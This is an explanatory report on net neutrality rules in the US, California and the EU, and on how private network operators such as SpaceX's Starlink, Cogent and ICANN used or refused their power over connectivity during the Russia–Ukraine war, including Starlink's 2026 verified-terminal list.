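Wehe, a phone app built by a team led from Northeastern University, tests for throttling by replaying recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube, then a copy with every bit flipped, which carriers do not recognise. If the recognisable version runs significantly slower, some network on the path is treating that traffic differently. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) used 1,045,413 measurements that volunteers made over a year and identified 30 providers in 7 countries that did this. In Northeastern University's *New research shows that, post net neutrality, internet providers are slowing down* (2018), David Choffnes, who led the work, said that nearly every US mobile carrier throttled, often to about 1.5 megabits per second. Bloomberg's August 2019 report on the study said that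 AT&T slowed Netflix in 70 per cent of tests and YouTube in 74 per cent but never slowed Amazon's Prime Video, while T-Mobile slowed Prime Video in about half of tests and did not slow Skype.

These results show that carriers sort traffic by application, and do so unevenly, but not that the repeal caused this, since data collection began in January 2018, five months before the federal rules lapsed. The volunteers were not a random sample, and Shmeis, Abdullah and colleagues noted that Wehe cannot identify which network on the path slowed the traffic. The targets were mostly video services. A limit of 1.5 megabits per second would barely affect a text chatbot, so a carrier that wanted to degrade one would have to throttle it much harder or add delay.

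There is less evidence on zero-rating. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) found one case study, of a T-Mobile video offer in the United States, and no work comparing current practices across operators or countries.

Economists disagree on whether net neutrality rules reduce investment. *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues, 2022) compared 32 rich countries from 2003 to 2019 and estimated that the rules cut investment in fibre by 22 to 25 per cent. *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (Christopher Hooton, 2020) examined the American rule changes of 2010 and 2015 and found no effect on telecoms investment. Hooton had been chief economist of the Internet Association, a lobby group for large online companies that supported the rules.

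The two findings could both be true, because fibre is only part of what telecoms firms buy and they may have shifted money elsewhere. It is also hard to isolate the effect of neutrality rules by comparing countries, because those that adopt them often change other telecoms rules in the same years, while a study of one country covers few rule changes. A fall of a fifth in new fibre would be a serious loss, but on this evidence it is possible rather than certain, and far from established.

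### California and the European Union

California passed its own neutrality law in 2018. The classification of broadband as an information service, which had defeated the federal rules, helped the state law survive. When the FCC repealed its own rules, it also tried to forbid state neutrality laws. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but not the ban on state laws, because an agency that said it lacked authority to regulate broadband could not stop the states from doing so. A federal appeals court in San Francisco let California enforce its law on similar grounds in 2022. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported that the Sixth Circuit ruling left state laws in force.

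California's net neutrality law bans blocking, throttling and paid fast lanes. It also bans zero-rating (exempting a service from data allowances) in return for payment, and zero-rating some services in a category but not the rest. A mobile company may therefore zero-rate all chatbots if nobody pays for it, but may not zero-rate only one. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who has long argued for such rules, reported that AT&T and Verizon promptly stopped zero-rating their own video apps once the state could enforce the law. She was writing about a threat to the law in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026).

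A condition on federal broadband money threatens California's net neutrality law. The state's $1.42 billion award to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses includes Condition 50, which bars California from enforcing its neutrality, affordability and public-safety rules against any provider that receives a share. The condition would last fourteen years and cover everything those providers sell in the state. The providers include Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's satellite service and Starlink, which is due to receive $22 million. The NTIA, the federal agency that runs the programme, argues that the state rules discourage construction. California took the money in November 2026 but contested the condition, according to Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*. The NTIA answered that the award terms are the entire agreement, according to the Dispute Index's tracking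 page, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported no change in the agency's position on 5 November. Until the two sides settle or a court rules, it is unclear how much of the law California can still apply to its largest providers.

The European Union's legislature wrote its net neutrality rule directly, so the EU never had to choose between two categories. Regulation 2015/2120 gives users a right to reach the content and services they choose and requires providers to treat all traffic equally. Providers may manage traffic for technical reasons but not commercial ones. They may block or slow particular services only to obey the law, protect the network or deal with exceptional congestion. They may also sell *specialised services*, which need a guaranteed quality that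 ordinary access cannot provide, if this does not worsen ordinary access.

The regulation does not mention zero-rating, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on it. Telenor, a mobile operator in Hungary, exempted selected messaging and music apps from customers' data allowances. Once a customer had used up the allowance, Telenor blocked or slowed everything except those apps. In September 2020 the court held that this broke the regulation. In September 2021, in three cases about Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom in Germany, it held that a zero-rating option of this kind is itself unequal treatment for commercial reasons, even if the provider slows no other traffic. The German regulator then ordered both companies to withdraw the offers.

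The European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026, which would amend the 2015 regulation and replace several other telecoms laws (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Digital networks act legislation*, 2026). The European Parliament's official summary, *Digital Networks Act*, says the proposal fully preserves the neutrality principles. Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026) also expected only limited changes, mainly a power for the Commission to set binding rules on specialised services. The digital rights group epicenter.works objected in *The EU Commission is gutting net neutrality* (2026) that this power could put politicians in charge of the rules and open the way to paid fast lanes. The proposal was still before EU lawmakers in June 2026, when a coalition asked them to delete three of its articles and keep the 2015 regulation separate (ACT, *Joint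 Statement on the Open Internet and IP Interconnection*, 2026). How broadly "specialised services" is defined matters for AI because an operator could present its own assistant as one.

### A provider that slows every chatbot but its own

If a mobile company launched a chatbot and slowed all the others until they were barely usable, most customers would probably blame the slow chatbots. Srinivasan made the same point about Netflix viewers, who have no particular reason to suspect their internet provider when a video stalls.

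No US federal rule stops an internet provider from restricting which chatbots its customers can use. The main remaining protection is the law against deception, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC has no power over common carriers acting as such, but it can act against internet providers because they are classified as information services. In 2019 AT&T paid $60 million to settle the FTC's claim that it had sold "unlimited" data without properly disclosing that it slowed heavy users. A provider that clearly advertised its chatbot policy would face little risk from a case like that, so providers in states without their own neutrality law can now restrict chatbots if they disclose it, as Srinivasan described. An AI company could sue under antitrust law, but it would have to prove market power, and the case could take years.

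In California the company would be breaking the ban on throttling, and advertising the practice openly would probably not make it legal. The state's definition of internet access resembles the federal wording that Kavanaugh relied on, and it also covers services that a provider uses to evade the law. Zero-rating only its own chatbot would also be illegal. The state might be unable to act, however, if the company was one of those named in the federal award, which include Starlink, whose owner sells Grok.

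The slowing would also break EU law, even if the customer agreed to it. The company could try calling its chatbot a specialised service, but text chatbots work well over ordinary internet access. An assistant that processes live video would have a better claim to that status. Even then, the company could guarantee capacity for its own product but could not slow the others.

### A cutoff in wartime

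None of the three bodies of law would stop a satellite company from switching off an army's terminals. The simplest reason is geography, since California protects customers in California, the EU regulation covers access within the Union, and the FCC's rules covered service in the United States. The FCC's definition also reached only a "mass-market retail service", as the Sixth Circuit noted, and California uses similar words, so neither definition covers a military service sold under a negotiated contract.

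Even a household customer inside the territory would have trouble using neutrality laws to challenge a disconnection, a geofence or a speed cap, because these laws compare the treatment of one kind of traffic with another and such measures affect all traffic alike. Slowing only the video from drones and leaving e-mail alone would look much more like throttling, but the FCC's rules had an exception for the needs of national security authorities, and the EU's rules have one for measures that the law requires. The common carrier's duty to serve could have done more for American households.

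A 2018 case in California comes closer to the wartime problem. During the Mendocino Complex Fire, Verizon slowed the connection that Santa Clara County firefighters were using to coordinate crews, and refused to restore it unless they bought a more expensive plan. The slowdown did not single out any application, so an ordinary ban on throttling would not clearly have covered it. California responded in 2019 with a law that forbids mobile providers from throttling first responders during emergencies, whatever they are sending. Condition 50 would stop the state from enforcing that law too.

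## Satellite internet in Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

From the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's army used SpaceX's satellite network, though the company had no clear legal duty to serve it. SpaceX kept most of the army online for most of the war. It also refused to extend service to Crimea, reportedly cut service around Kherson during an offensive, and limited Ukraine's use of the network with drones. The US government responded by paying for the service on terms it kept secret.

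### Online within a day

On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink as internet blackouts spread across the country. Musk replied within twelve hours that the service was active, and SpaceX took two days to ship more terminals, according to *Starlink and the Russia-Ukraine War*, an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. By May, about 150,000 people in Ukraine were using Starlink every day.

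The army adopted it just as quickly. The fighting had destroyed mobile and internet networks, and a Starlink dish let a unit reach its headquarters and send back drone video, which gunners used to correct their aim. In July the commander-in-chief, General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wrote to Musk that the military had deployed about 4,000 terminals and was losing around 500 a month. He asked for 6,200 more, plus 500 a month to replace losses. At that rate the army would have run out in eight months without new supplies, so Ukraine depended on SpaceX for the hardware as well as the signal. One Ukrainian commander told *The Economist* that "Starlink is our oxygen" and that the army would collapse into chaos without it. Open Forum's *The public-private partnership of war* repeated the "oxygen" remark.

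Nobody had negotiated this arrangement as a whole. *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (Farrow, 2023), a *New Yorker* investigation, traced the terminals to SpaceX's donations, American aid contracts, European governments and fund-raising among Ukrainians in Silicon Valley. Three people who helped bring in the terminals told Farrow they had overlooked how much would depend on Musk personally.

In a letter of 8 September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not go on paying for satellite service in Ukraine. *Musk's SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services* (Marquardt, CNN) gives the figures from documents CNN obtained. SpaceX wanted the US military to cover the Ukrainian government's and army's use, at $124 million for the rest of 2022 and nearly $380 million for a full year. By the company's count, others had paid some or all of the price of about 85 per cent of the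 20,000 terminals in Ukraine, and about 30 per cent of the cost of the service. SpaceX valued that service at up to $4,500 a month per terminal, although most users had signed up for a $500 plan and an ordinary consumer plan in Ukraine cost $60. SpaceX had plainly given a lot, but the value of its contribution depends on which of these prices is used.

### The refusal near Crimea

That same September, Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones. The satellite link on such a drone lets a distant operator steer it and identify targets from its video, as the analyst Sidharth Kaushal explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). The drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

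A year later, Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* claimed that Musk had feared the attack would set off a nuclear war and had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had deactivated nothing, because coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it as far as Sevastopol. Isaacson then withdrew the claim. He wrote that he had mistakenly thought Musk made the policy on the night of the attack, but that Musk now said it was older and the Ukrainians had not known about it. In *An explosive Elon Musk biography is just hitting shelves*, Darcy reported the retraction and the publisher's promise to correct later editions.

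The evidence for the refusal is strong, since Musk described it himself and defended it. No source now supports the claim that he switched off a working connection during the attack, but Isaacson's correction is not independent evidence, because he relied on Musk for both versions. Musk said that the area was never activated, while *The Washington Post*, which had printed an extract from the book, said in its correction that he had "already disabled" coverage there before the attack began. If the newspaper was right, SpaceX did withdraw service near Crimea, but before the attack and without telling its users. In either case, Ukraine planned a naval attack that relied on a connection that did not exist, because it did not know where SpaceX's coverage ended.

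Musk gave two reasons for refusing. He first said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". A few days later he told a conference that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the government's approval. The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether this was so and had received no reply when it published. Both reasons could be true, but if sanctions barred the service, Musk could not lawfully have agreed on his own, and the decision was partly Washington's. Musk also said that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on, and that no such order came.

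### The shutdown around Kherson

At the end of the same month, Ukrainian troops advancing in the south and east suddenly lost their connections. The fullest account is a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which the Daily Asian Age ran as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, and their hexagonal cells went dark on the company's internal map. Parts of Donetsk province also lost service.

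People on the Ukrainian side also told Reuters that drones watching Russian forces went dark and that long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim had trouble hitting their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed as a result to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine retook the town that autumn, so the shutdown delayed its advance there but did not stop it. The soldiers lost video and messages that people were using, and none of the accounts describes an AI system that failed, so the episode is evidence about AI only by analogy.

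SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error, and neither Musk nor Nicolls responded to Reuters.

Several reporters described the outage long before Reuters did, which is good evidence that it happened. Marquardt's sources said in October 2022 that it hit the entire front line as it stood on 30 September, without warning. The *Financial Times* had already quoted a senior Ukrainian official who called the loss of communication "catastrophic". Musk did not dispute that report, saying only that events on the battlefield were classified. A signals soldier told Farrow that commanders had to drive towards the fighting to get within radio range.

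The evidence that Musk personally ordered the cutoff is weaker but still substantial. It rests on three unnamed Reuters sources, who agreed about the order and placed it on or around 30 September. The soldier's account allows for a less deliberate cause. "We crossed this border and the Starlink stopped working," he told Farrow, which is what would happen if SpaceX had left an old geofence in place while the army moved past it. But Reuters described staff switching off terminals that had been working. An order to end coverage at that day's front line would explain both accounts, and why, according to Marquardt's source, Ukraine afterwards had to ask for service each time it liberated an area.

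Musk's motive is the least certain part of the account. The three people believed that he feared a Russian nuclear response, but Reuters could not establish what had prompted the order. In March 2025, four months before the report, Musk wrote that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals", though if the three people are right, he had already ordered some turned off. *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025) covers both the promise and the allegation.

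### What the Pentagon paid to prevent

In October 2022 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, called Musk from a hotel in Paris to ask for time to arrange a contract. Musk told him that he could see "the entire war unfolding" on a map of Starlink activity, so he could tell roughly where the army was from the same network that carried its messages. After fifteen minutes Musk agreed to wait. On 15 October, a day after threatening to end his financial support, he tweeted "The hell with it" and said that SpaceX would keep paying (Barton, 2022, *Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine*).

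Nine days later, 1,300 of the army's terminals went offline over an unpaid bill. Ukraine had bought them from a British company in March for combat-related operations, and SpaceX charged $2,500 a month for each, or $3.25 million a month in total. Ukraine had asked Britain to pay because it could no longer afford the service, but the two governments agreed that other military equipment mattered more. The army rotated the terminals out of use before the service stopped, which limited the damage. Even so, an ordinary billing dispute disconnected about thirteen times as many terminals as the minimum that Reuters reported for Kherson. In *Ukraine suffered a comms outage when 1,300 SpaceX satellite units went offline*, Marquardt and Lyngaas also quoted a senior Pentagon official who wanted SpaceX's commitments in writing "because we worry he'll change his mind".

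The next restriction was on how Ukraine used the service. On 8 February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized", according to Albon (2023). She told reporters afterwards that SpaceX had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with it, but would not say what they were. Roulette (2023), in *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*, reported that she considered military communications acceptable but objected to offensive use. She said the company's agreement with Ukraine was for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals, banks and families.

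That distinction is hard to apply, because an artillery unit can use the same dish to talk to headquarters and to aim. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier bills, if SpaceX was charging the army for terminals used in combat. A Ukrainian military official called Shotwell's remarks "strange", given how openly Ukraine used Starlink in combat. Fedorov was more careful. In a statement reported by Fortune (2023), he called Musk one of the biggest private donors to Ukraine's future victory and put SpaceX's contribution above $100 million. Ukraine had little to gain from a public quarrel with its only supplier of this kind of service.

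In March, US Senator Mark Kelly asked the head of US Space Command whether Ukraine's access was connected to the government's relationship with companies like SpaceX, and the general answered "Yes". Military planners were considering a type of contract from the 1950s to stop private operators from cutting off wartime communications, according to GovExec (2024).

The Pentagon confirmed on 1 June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. It withheld the contract's cost, scope and length, citing operational security, as Defense One's *Pentagon Buying Musk’s Starlink for Ukraine* (2023) and Defense News (2023) reported. According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Wins Pentagon Deal for Starlink in Ukraine* (2023), the money was expected to come from the Ukraine Security Assistance Initiative, a fund for the country's longer-term defence.

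Kahl told Farrow that the purpose of the contract was to "lock in services across Ukraine" and at least stop Musk from switching everything off. During the 2022 outages, the Pentagon had no contract that it could accuse SpaceX of breaking. A contract would fix that and settle who paid. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they also dealt with the other problems, such as where the geofence ran, whether Ukraine could steer drones over the network and how much notice SpaceX had to give of a change. Ukrainian officials told Farrow that they had seen no further interruptions as of August 2023.

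Starshield, which SpaceX announced in December 2022 as a business unit for national-security customers, uses an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or hack than ordinary Starlink's. An early agreement through the US military's European Command connected 500 terminals for about $40 million, or about $80,000 each. In August 2024 the Pentagon signed a second contract to extend Starshield access to 2,500 more terminals already in Ukraine. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024) revealed the contract that December. Both contracts ran into 2025.

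Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, so the 3,000 covered by Starshield were at most about 6 per cent of the total, if none had been lost. Starshield gave their users a better signal and made a US military office the buyer, but SpaceX still owned the satellites and the controls. In October 2026 Ukraine reported throttling on Starshield itself.

### Backbone carriers and domain names

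Other network owners had to decide in the first weeks of the war whether to keep serving Russia. On 3 March 2022 Cogent, the American backbone carrier, emailed its Russian customers that it would end all their services at 5 p.m. GMT the next day, citing sanctions and the uncertain security situation. The Benton Institute's *Key US provider of Internet to Russia cuts service there* reports that Cogent's chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, said he did not want to keep ordinary Russians offline but did want to deny their government a means of launching cyberattacks and spreading propaganda.

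Cogent was one of the largest carriers in the world, but its withdrawal had a modest effect on Russia. Madory (2022) found in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, a study by the network-monitoring company Kentik, that the mobile operator VEON and the fibre operator Transtelecom lost Cogent's service at 17:05, five minutes after the deadline. Rostelecom, the state telephone company, was still using it three days later. Cogent was working to accommodate some customers who had asked for more time, according to Silicon Republic's *Internet backbone provider Cogent cuts Russia off* (2022). Even without Cogent, Rostelecom could buy capacity from Vodafone, Telecom Italia, Arelion or Lumen. The withdrawal also affected Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, because VEON and Transtelecom carry traffic for networks there.

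Lumen, also American, was the top international carrier serving Russia. On 7 March it said it would take no new business there, and a day later it decided to disconnect its existing customers as well. It told Krebs on Security (2022), a cybersecurity news site, that the risk of action by the Russian state had become too great, although it had not yet seen any disruption. Two private companies had each chosen to leave the Russian market within a week. Russia stayed online through other carriers but depended on them more. Campbell and Gahnberg (2022), in *Internet Impact Brief*, warned that the impact could be significant because Cogent's customers included some of Russia's largest networks.

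On 28 February, two days after asking Musk to switch on Starlink, Fedorov (2022) also wrote to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. He asked it to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, help cancel the security certificates of sites using them, and shut down the root servers (machines at the top of the address-lookup system) in Moscow and St Petersburg. He planned to ask RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in the region, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

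Both organisations refused. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN existed to make sure the internet worked and that its agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains unilaterally. He wrote that it would stay neutral "regardless of the provocations". *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (Peregrine, 2022) passes on a message to ICANN's community leaders, which added that ICANN's role in national domains is mostly to check requests that come from the country itself. Andrew Sullivan, president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, also opposed disconnection. He wrote that cutting off a population would stop the truth from getting into Russia as well as stopping disinformation from leaving.

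Deleting .ru would have done far more harm than losing Cogent, because most of the world finds websites through the single list that ICANN coordinates. But ICANN had rules written before the war, while SpaceX had published none specifying where Ukraine's coverage would end. Lischewski (2022), in *More than Names and Numbers?*, thought ICANN's neutrality alone did not settle whether a private body should hold such power, and recommended giving more groups a say in its decisions. Strict neutrality would have been as awkward for Starlink as the Hague Convention's impartiality condition, because Ukraine would have lost much of its advantage.

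### May a private firm refuse to join an attack?

In April 2022, Fitzgerald and Thompson (2022) asked in *What Does Starlink's Participation in Ukrainian Defense Reveal About U.S. Space Policy?* whether American policy was ready to control private companies in space. By the end of 2024 most observers had concluded that it was not, though they disagreed about whether SpaceX had behaved badly.

Musk's defenders argued that a private company may decline to take part in an attack. The Libertarian Institute's *Musk Comes Under Fire for Preventing Ukraine Attack on Russia* (2023) said the Crimea decision was consistent with SpaceX's policy of not letting its technology be used in attacks. The argument is good in the case of Crimea, because the request came in the middle of the night, the target was a nuclear power's fleet, and SpaceX would have had to turn on service that was not already active.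 A former White House staff member also told Reuters that some senior US officials took the Russian threats seriously. The argument is much weaker in the case of Kherson, where the troops were fighting on Ukrainian soil with a service they already had, and SpaceX could have stayed out of the battle by leaving the network on.

Critics answered that Musk's refusal also caused harm. According to DW's *Ukraine* (2023), Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that the fleet Musk had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities and kill civilians. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *When a CEO Plays President* objected, as its title suggests, to a CEO taking on a president's role. Musk partly conceded this point when he said he would have obeyed a presidential order, since that accepts that an elected official could properly have made the decision. As far as the public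 record shows, the Biden administration did not make the decision and left it to SpaceX.

American officials mostly drew a lesson about procurement. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, said that commercial systems without assured availability are "not something we can rely upon in wartime". Copp (2023) reported in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that before the Crimea refusal there had been little attention to whether contracts should say that the military could use a service in combat. The Belfer Center's analysis blamed the informal way Ukraine had acquired Starlink, with no government institution securing the terms at the start, but also credited that informality with getting terminals into the country in days. The Taipei Times (2023) pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also been essential to Ukraine's defence, and that their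 wartime status was no clearer than SpaceX's.

Charles Galbreath, a retired US Space Force colonel, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2024 that competition from rival networks would erode Musk's influence, though SpaceX would keep some leverage because the military also needs its rockets. Other suppliers might also behave differently from SpaceX. Matt Desch, who runs the satellite company Iridium, said he would be very reluctant to switch off a whole area, since that would also cut off aid workers and emergency systems on aircraft, but would disable a particular device if given a lawful order and the information to identify it. Iridium sells through hundreds of resellers and usually does not know who its users are, so it is less able to choose between them than SpaceX, which has had a verified list of approved terminals in Ukraine since 2026.

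Taiwan had already begun to look for alternatives to Starlink. Its connections depend on undersea cables that would be vulnerable in a war with China, and Musk had called the island an "integral part" of China. The government broke off talks with Starlink when Musk resisted its demand for a joint venture with majority local ownership. It then launched two experimental satellites as a step towards its own network, while a Taiwanese telecoms company signed a deal with OneWeb.

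## Choosing users one by one, 2024 to mid-2026

In 2022 SpaceX cut service to whole areas around Kherson, but by 2026 it was approving or refusing terminals one at a time. In Ukraine it worked from a list that the government drew up, cutting off much of the Russian army from Starlink within days. In Iran it connected people whose government had banned the service, and in South-East Asia it disconnected terminals near suspected scam centres.

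### What the operator knows about a terminal

A satellite operator knows which account pays for a terminal, which piece of hardware is connecting, where it is and how fast it is moving. The account can mislead, because the person who signed up may not be the user. Russian troops had terminals that came through third countries and were in the names of front men, according to Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*

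Hardware identity is harder to fake. Each Starlink kit has a serial number (the KIT number), and each terminal has its own identifier (the UTID). The open-source investigator Ruslan Leviev told Kolomychenko that Russian soldiers might still be able to tamper with terminals and change their serial numbers.

A terminal uses satellite navigation to find its position, which it needs to aim its antenna. The position is enough to tell a dish in Kyiv from one in Moscow, but it is much less useful where two armies are a few kilometres apart.

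Speed distinguishes a drone from a Starlink terminal in a trench. Ukraine had already disabled Ukrainian SIM cards that were moving too fast, to counter Russian drones carrying them, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). SpaceX's version reboots any terminal in Ukraine that exceeds 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes. A drone flying just above that speed would travel about three kilometres before losing its link. A rule based on speed alone affects Russian drones, Ukrainian drones and cars on a motorway alike.

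### How Russian troops came to rely on Starlink

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but by 2023 terminals smuggled through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf were reaching Russian soldiers. By 2024 a shop in the occupied town of Kreminna was selling them, according to *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026). Units used them to stream drone video to command posts, often over Discord, a chat platform designed for gamers. An officer far behind the front could then watch an assault and direct individual soldiers by radio or text message.

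Ukraine was slow to press for a general block because its own army would have suffered most. Volunteers and soldiers had bought many of the army's terminals privately, so neither SpaceX nor the government had a full record of which ones were Ukrainian. In February 2024 Fedorov, still the digital minister, said cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations. That spring he promised to restrict Russian use as far as possible, but that use kept growing through 2025.

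Ukraine changed its mind when Russia began putting Starlink terminals on attack drones. In autumn 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon fitted them to cheap fixed-wing aircraft, which could hunt vehicles 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. On 26 January 2026 a drone guided over Starlink circled above Kyiv for several hours, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry, which Fedorov now led, contacted SpaceX within hours of the first reports of such flights over Ukrainian cities, according to the official account in Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*.

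### The verified list

SpaceX's speed limit was in force by 31 January. On 1 February Ukraine's cabinet adopted Resolution 115, which created a *verified list*, or whitelist, of approved terminals. SpaceX refuses service to every other terminal in the country. The first batch covered terminals whose owners had applied by midnight on 3 February, and on 4 February Russian military bloggers reported that frontline troops had lost their connections.

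Ukraine's government decides who is on the list of approved Starlink users, and SpaceX enforces it. In *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, the Ministry of Defence said it was working with SpaceX at the government's initiative because Russian drones with Starlink flew low, resisted jamming and were hard to shoot down. Soldiers register through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Companies use Diia, the state's online services portal, and most may register no more than ten terminals. Civilians must apply in person at a government service centre or post office. A household that relies on Starlink therefore needs the state's approval as well as SpaceX's service to use a chatbot or anything else online.

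When registration began, Russian strikes on the power grid had left most Ukrainian service centres running on backup power, and queues formed early in the morning. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence acknowledged in *How to complete Starlink verification* that approval took up to 48 hours and that owners could not check whether a terminal was on the list. Despite the state's assurances, some soldiers and volunteers feared it would seize terminals they had bought themselves. Meduza also reported complaints that newly registered terminals would not reconnect.

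Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said the cutoff had caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems, according to the Polish think tank OSW (2026). He was responsible for the measure, so his statement is weak evidence against the soldiers' complaints.

Foreign residents had to wait longer to register terminals. Resolution 691, which took effect around the start of June, let foreigners and stateless people with residence permits do so, according to SUD.UA's *Starlink owners are required to report the transfer of the terminal* (2026). Until then, foreign aid workers and volunteers could not register a terminal in their own names. The resolution also let owners remove a lost or broken terminal from the list and correct typing errors, and gave them ten days to report that they had passed a terminal to somebody else.

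Neither the government nor the company offered a clear way to appeal. In February, the ministry published a list of common questions that included how to appeal against a block and who would administer the database. It answered that these were "security-related matters" and promised details once it had automated the process. SUD.UA's summary of the June changes includes no way to contest a refusal. There are good reasons to keep secret how the system detects Russian terminals, but they do not explain why a Ukrainian nurse with valid papers should have nobody to complain to.

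### A 75 per cent fall in traffic

The best-known measure of the cutoff comes from Doug Madory of Kentik, the network-monitoring company that had tracked Cogent's withdrawal from Russia, who found that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75 per cent. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reported that Cloudflare data also showed a sharp drop on 4 February. Traffic then settled at 25 to 30 per cent of its earlier level.

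Kentik generally works from traffic records that network operators share with it, and Cloudflare sees traffic to the websites it serves. Both measure the volume of data, not the number of terminals, so a unit that streams video all day counts for far more than a family that reads the news. If, for illustration, Russians had a quarter of the terminals and each carried nine times as much data as the average Ukrainian one, Russian terminals would have produced 75 per cent of the traffic. The figure is therefore compatible with Ukrainians having owned most of the terminals.

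Some of the lost traffic also came from Ukrainians who had not yet registered, and from any Ukrainian drones that the speed limit grounded. But traffic did not recover over the following weeks, as it should have if most of the loss came from Ukrainians who later registered. This suggests that most of it came from users who could not register, chiefly Russian troops. Fedorov, who had an obvious interest in reporting a large drop, gave a more direct measure. He said that the number of Russian video streams from the front had fallen to an eleventh of its previous level, according to dev.ua's *Starlink traffic in Ukraine dropped by 75% after terminal verification*.

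### The effect on Russian operations

The cutoff immediately and severely disrupted Russian forces. Ukrainian eavesdroppers played Naber dozens of intercepted messages, including one from a Russian soldier who said his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left. A Ukrainian drone operator said Russian artillery and mortar fire dropped drastically on the day of the cutoff. A Ukrainian brigade held the recordings, so Naber could not know how typical they were, but soldiers from other units described similar effects in their own sectors.

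Ukraine retook about 77 square miles (200 square kilometres) in the south-east in the days after the cutoff. Some of this gain may be due to the loss of Starlink, but Russia also disrupted its own army's communications. On 10 February Russia's internet censor began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video, though it later postponed the slowdown in the war zone.

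The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from late February, found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to strike Ukrainian supply lines. By mid-February, however, Russian shelling had picked up again, mostly against positions Russian gunners had mapped long before. Kolomychenko expected "inconvenience and inefficiency" for Russia rather than a collapse of command, since its troops still had radios and fibre-optic cable. Naber likewise found no fundamental shift along the front.

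Starlink was a chokepoint for the Russian army, even though the army had no right to use it, because Russia had no good substitute. Its Gonets satellites can carry only short text messages, and its planned low-orbit network, Rassvet, was far from ready. Russian units tried putting relays on drones to form a *mesh network*, in which each device passes on the others' data, but drone video quickly overloads such networks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales*. Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's new cables.

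As at Kherson, human pilots and officers who needed live video lost the link, and none of the reports describes an AI system that stopped working.

### Registering terminals for the enemy

Russian intelligence responded by paying Ukrainians to register terminals, so the registered owner of a terminal on the list may not be the person using it. UNN's *Russian troops are increasingly bypassing Starlink blocking through accounts of Ukrainian citizens* reported a black market in which a terminal registered to a Ukrainian could cost more than 100,000 roubles. Militarnyi reported that Russia was also blackmailing the families of Ukrainian prisoners of war into registering terminals.

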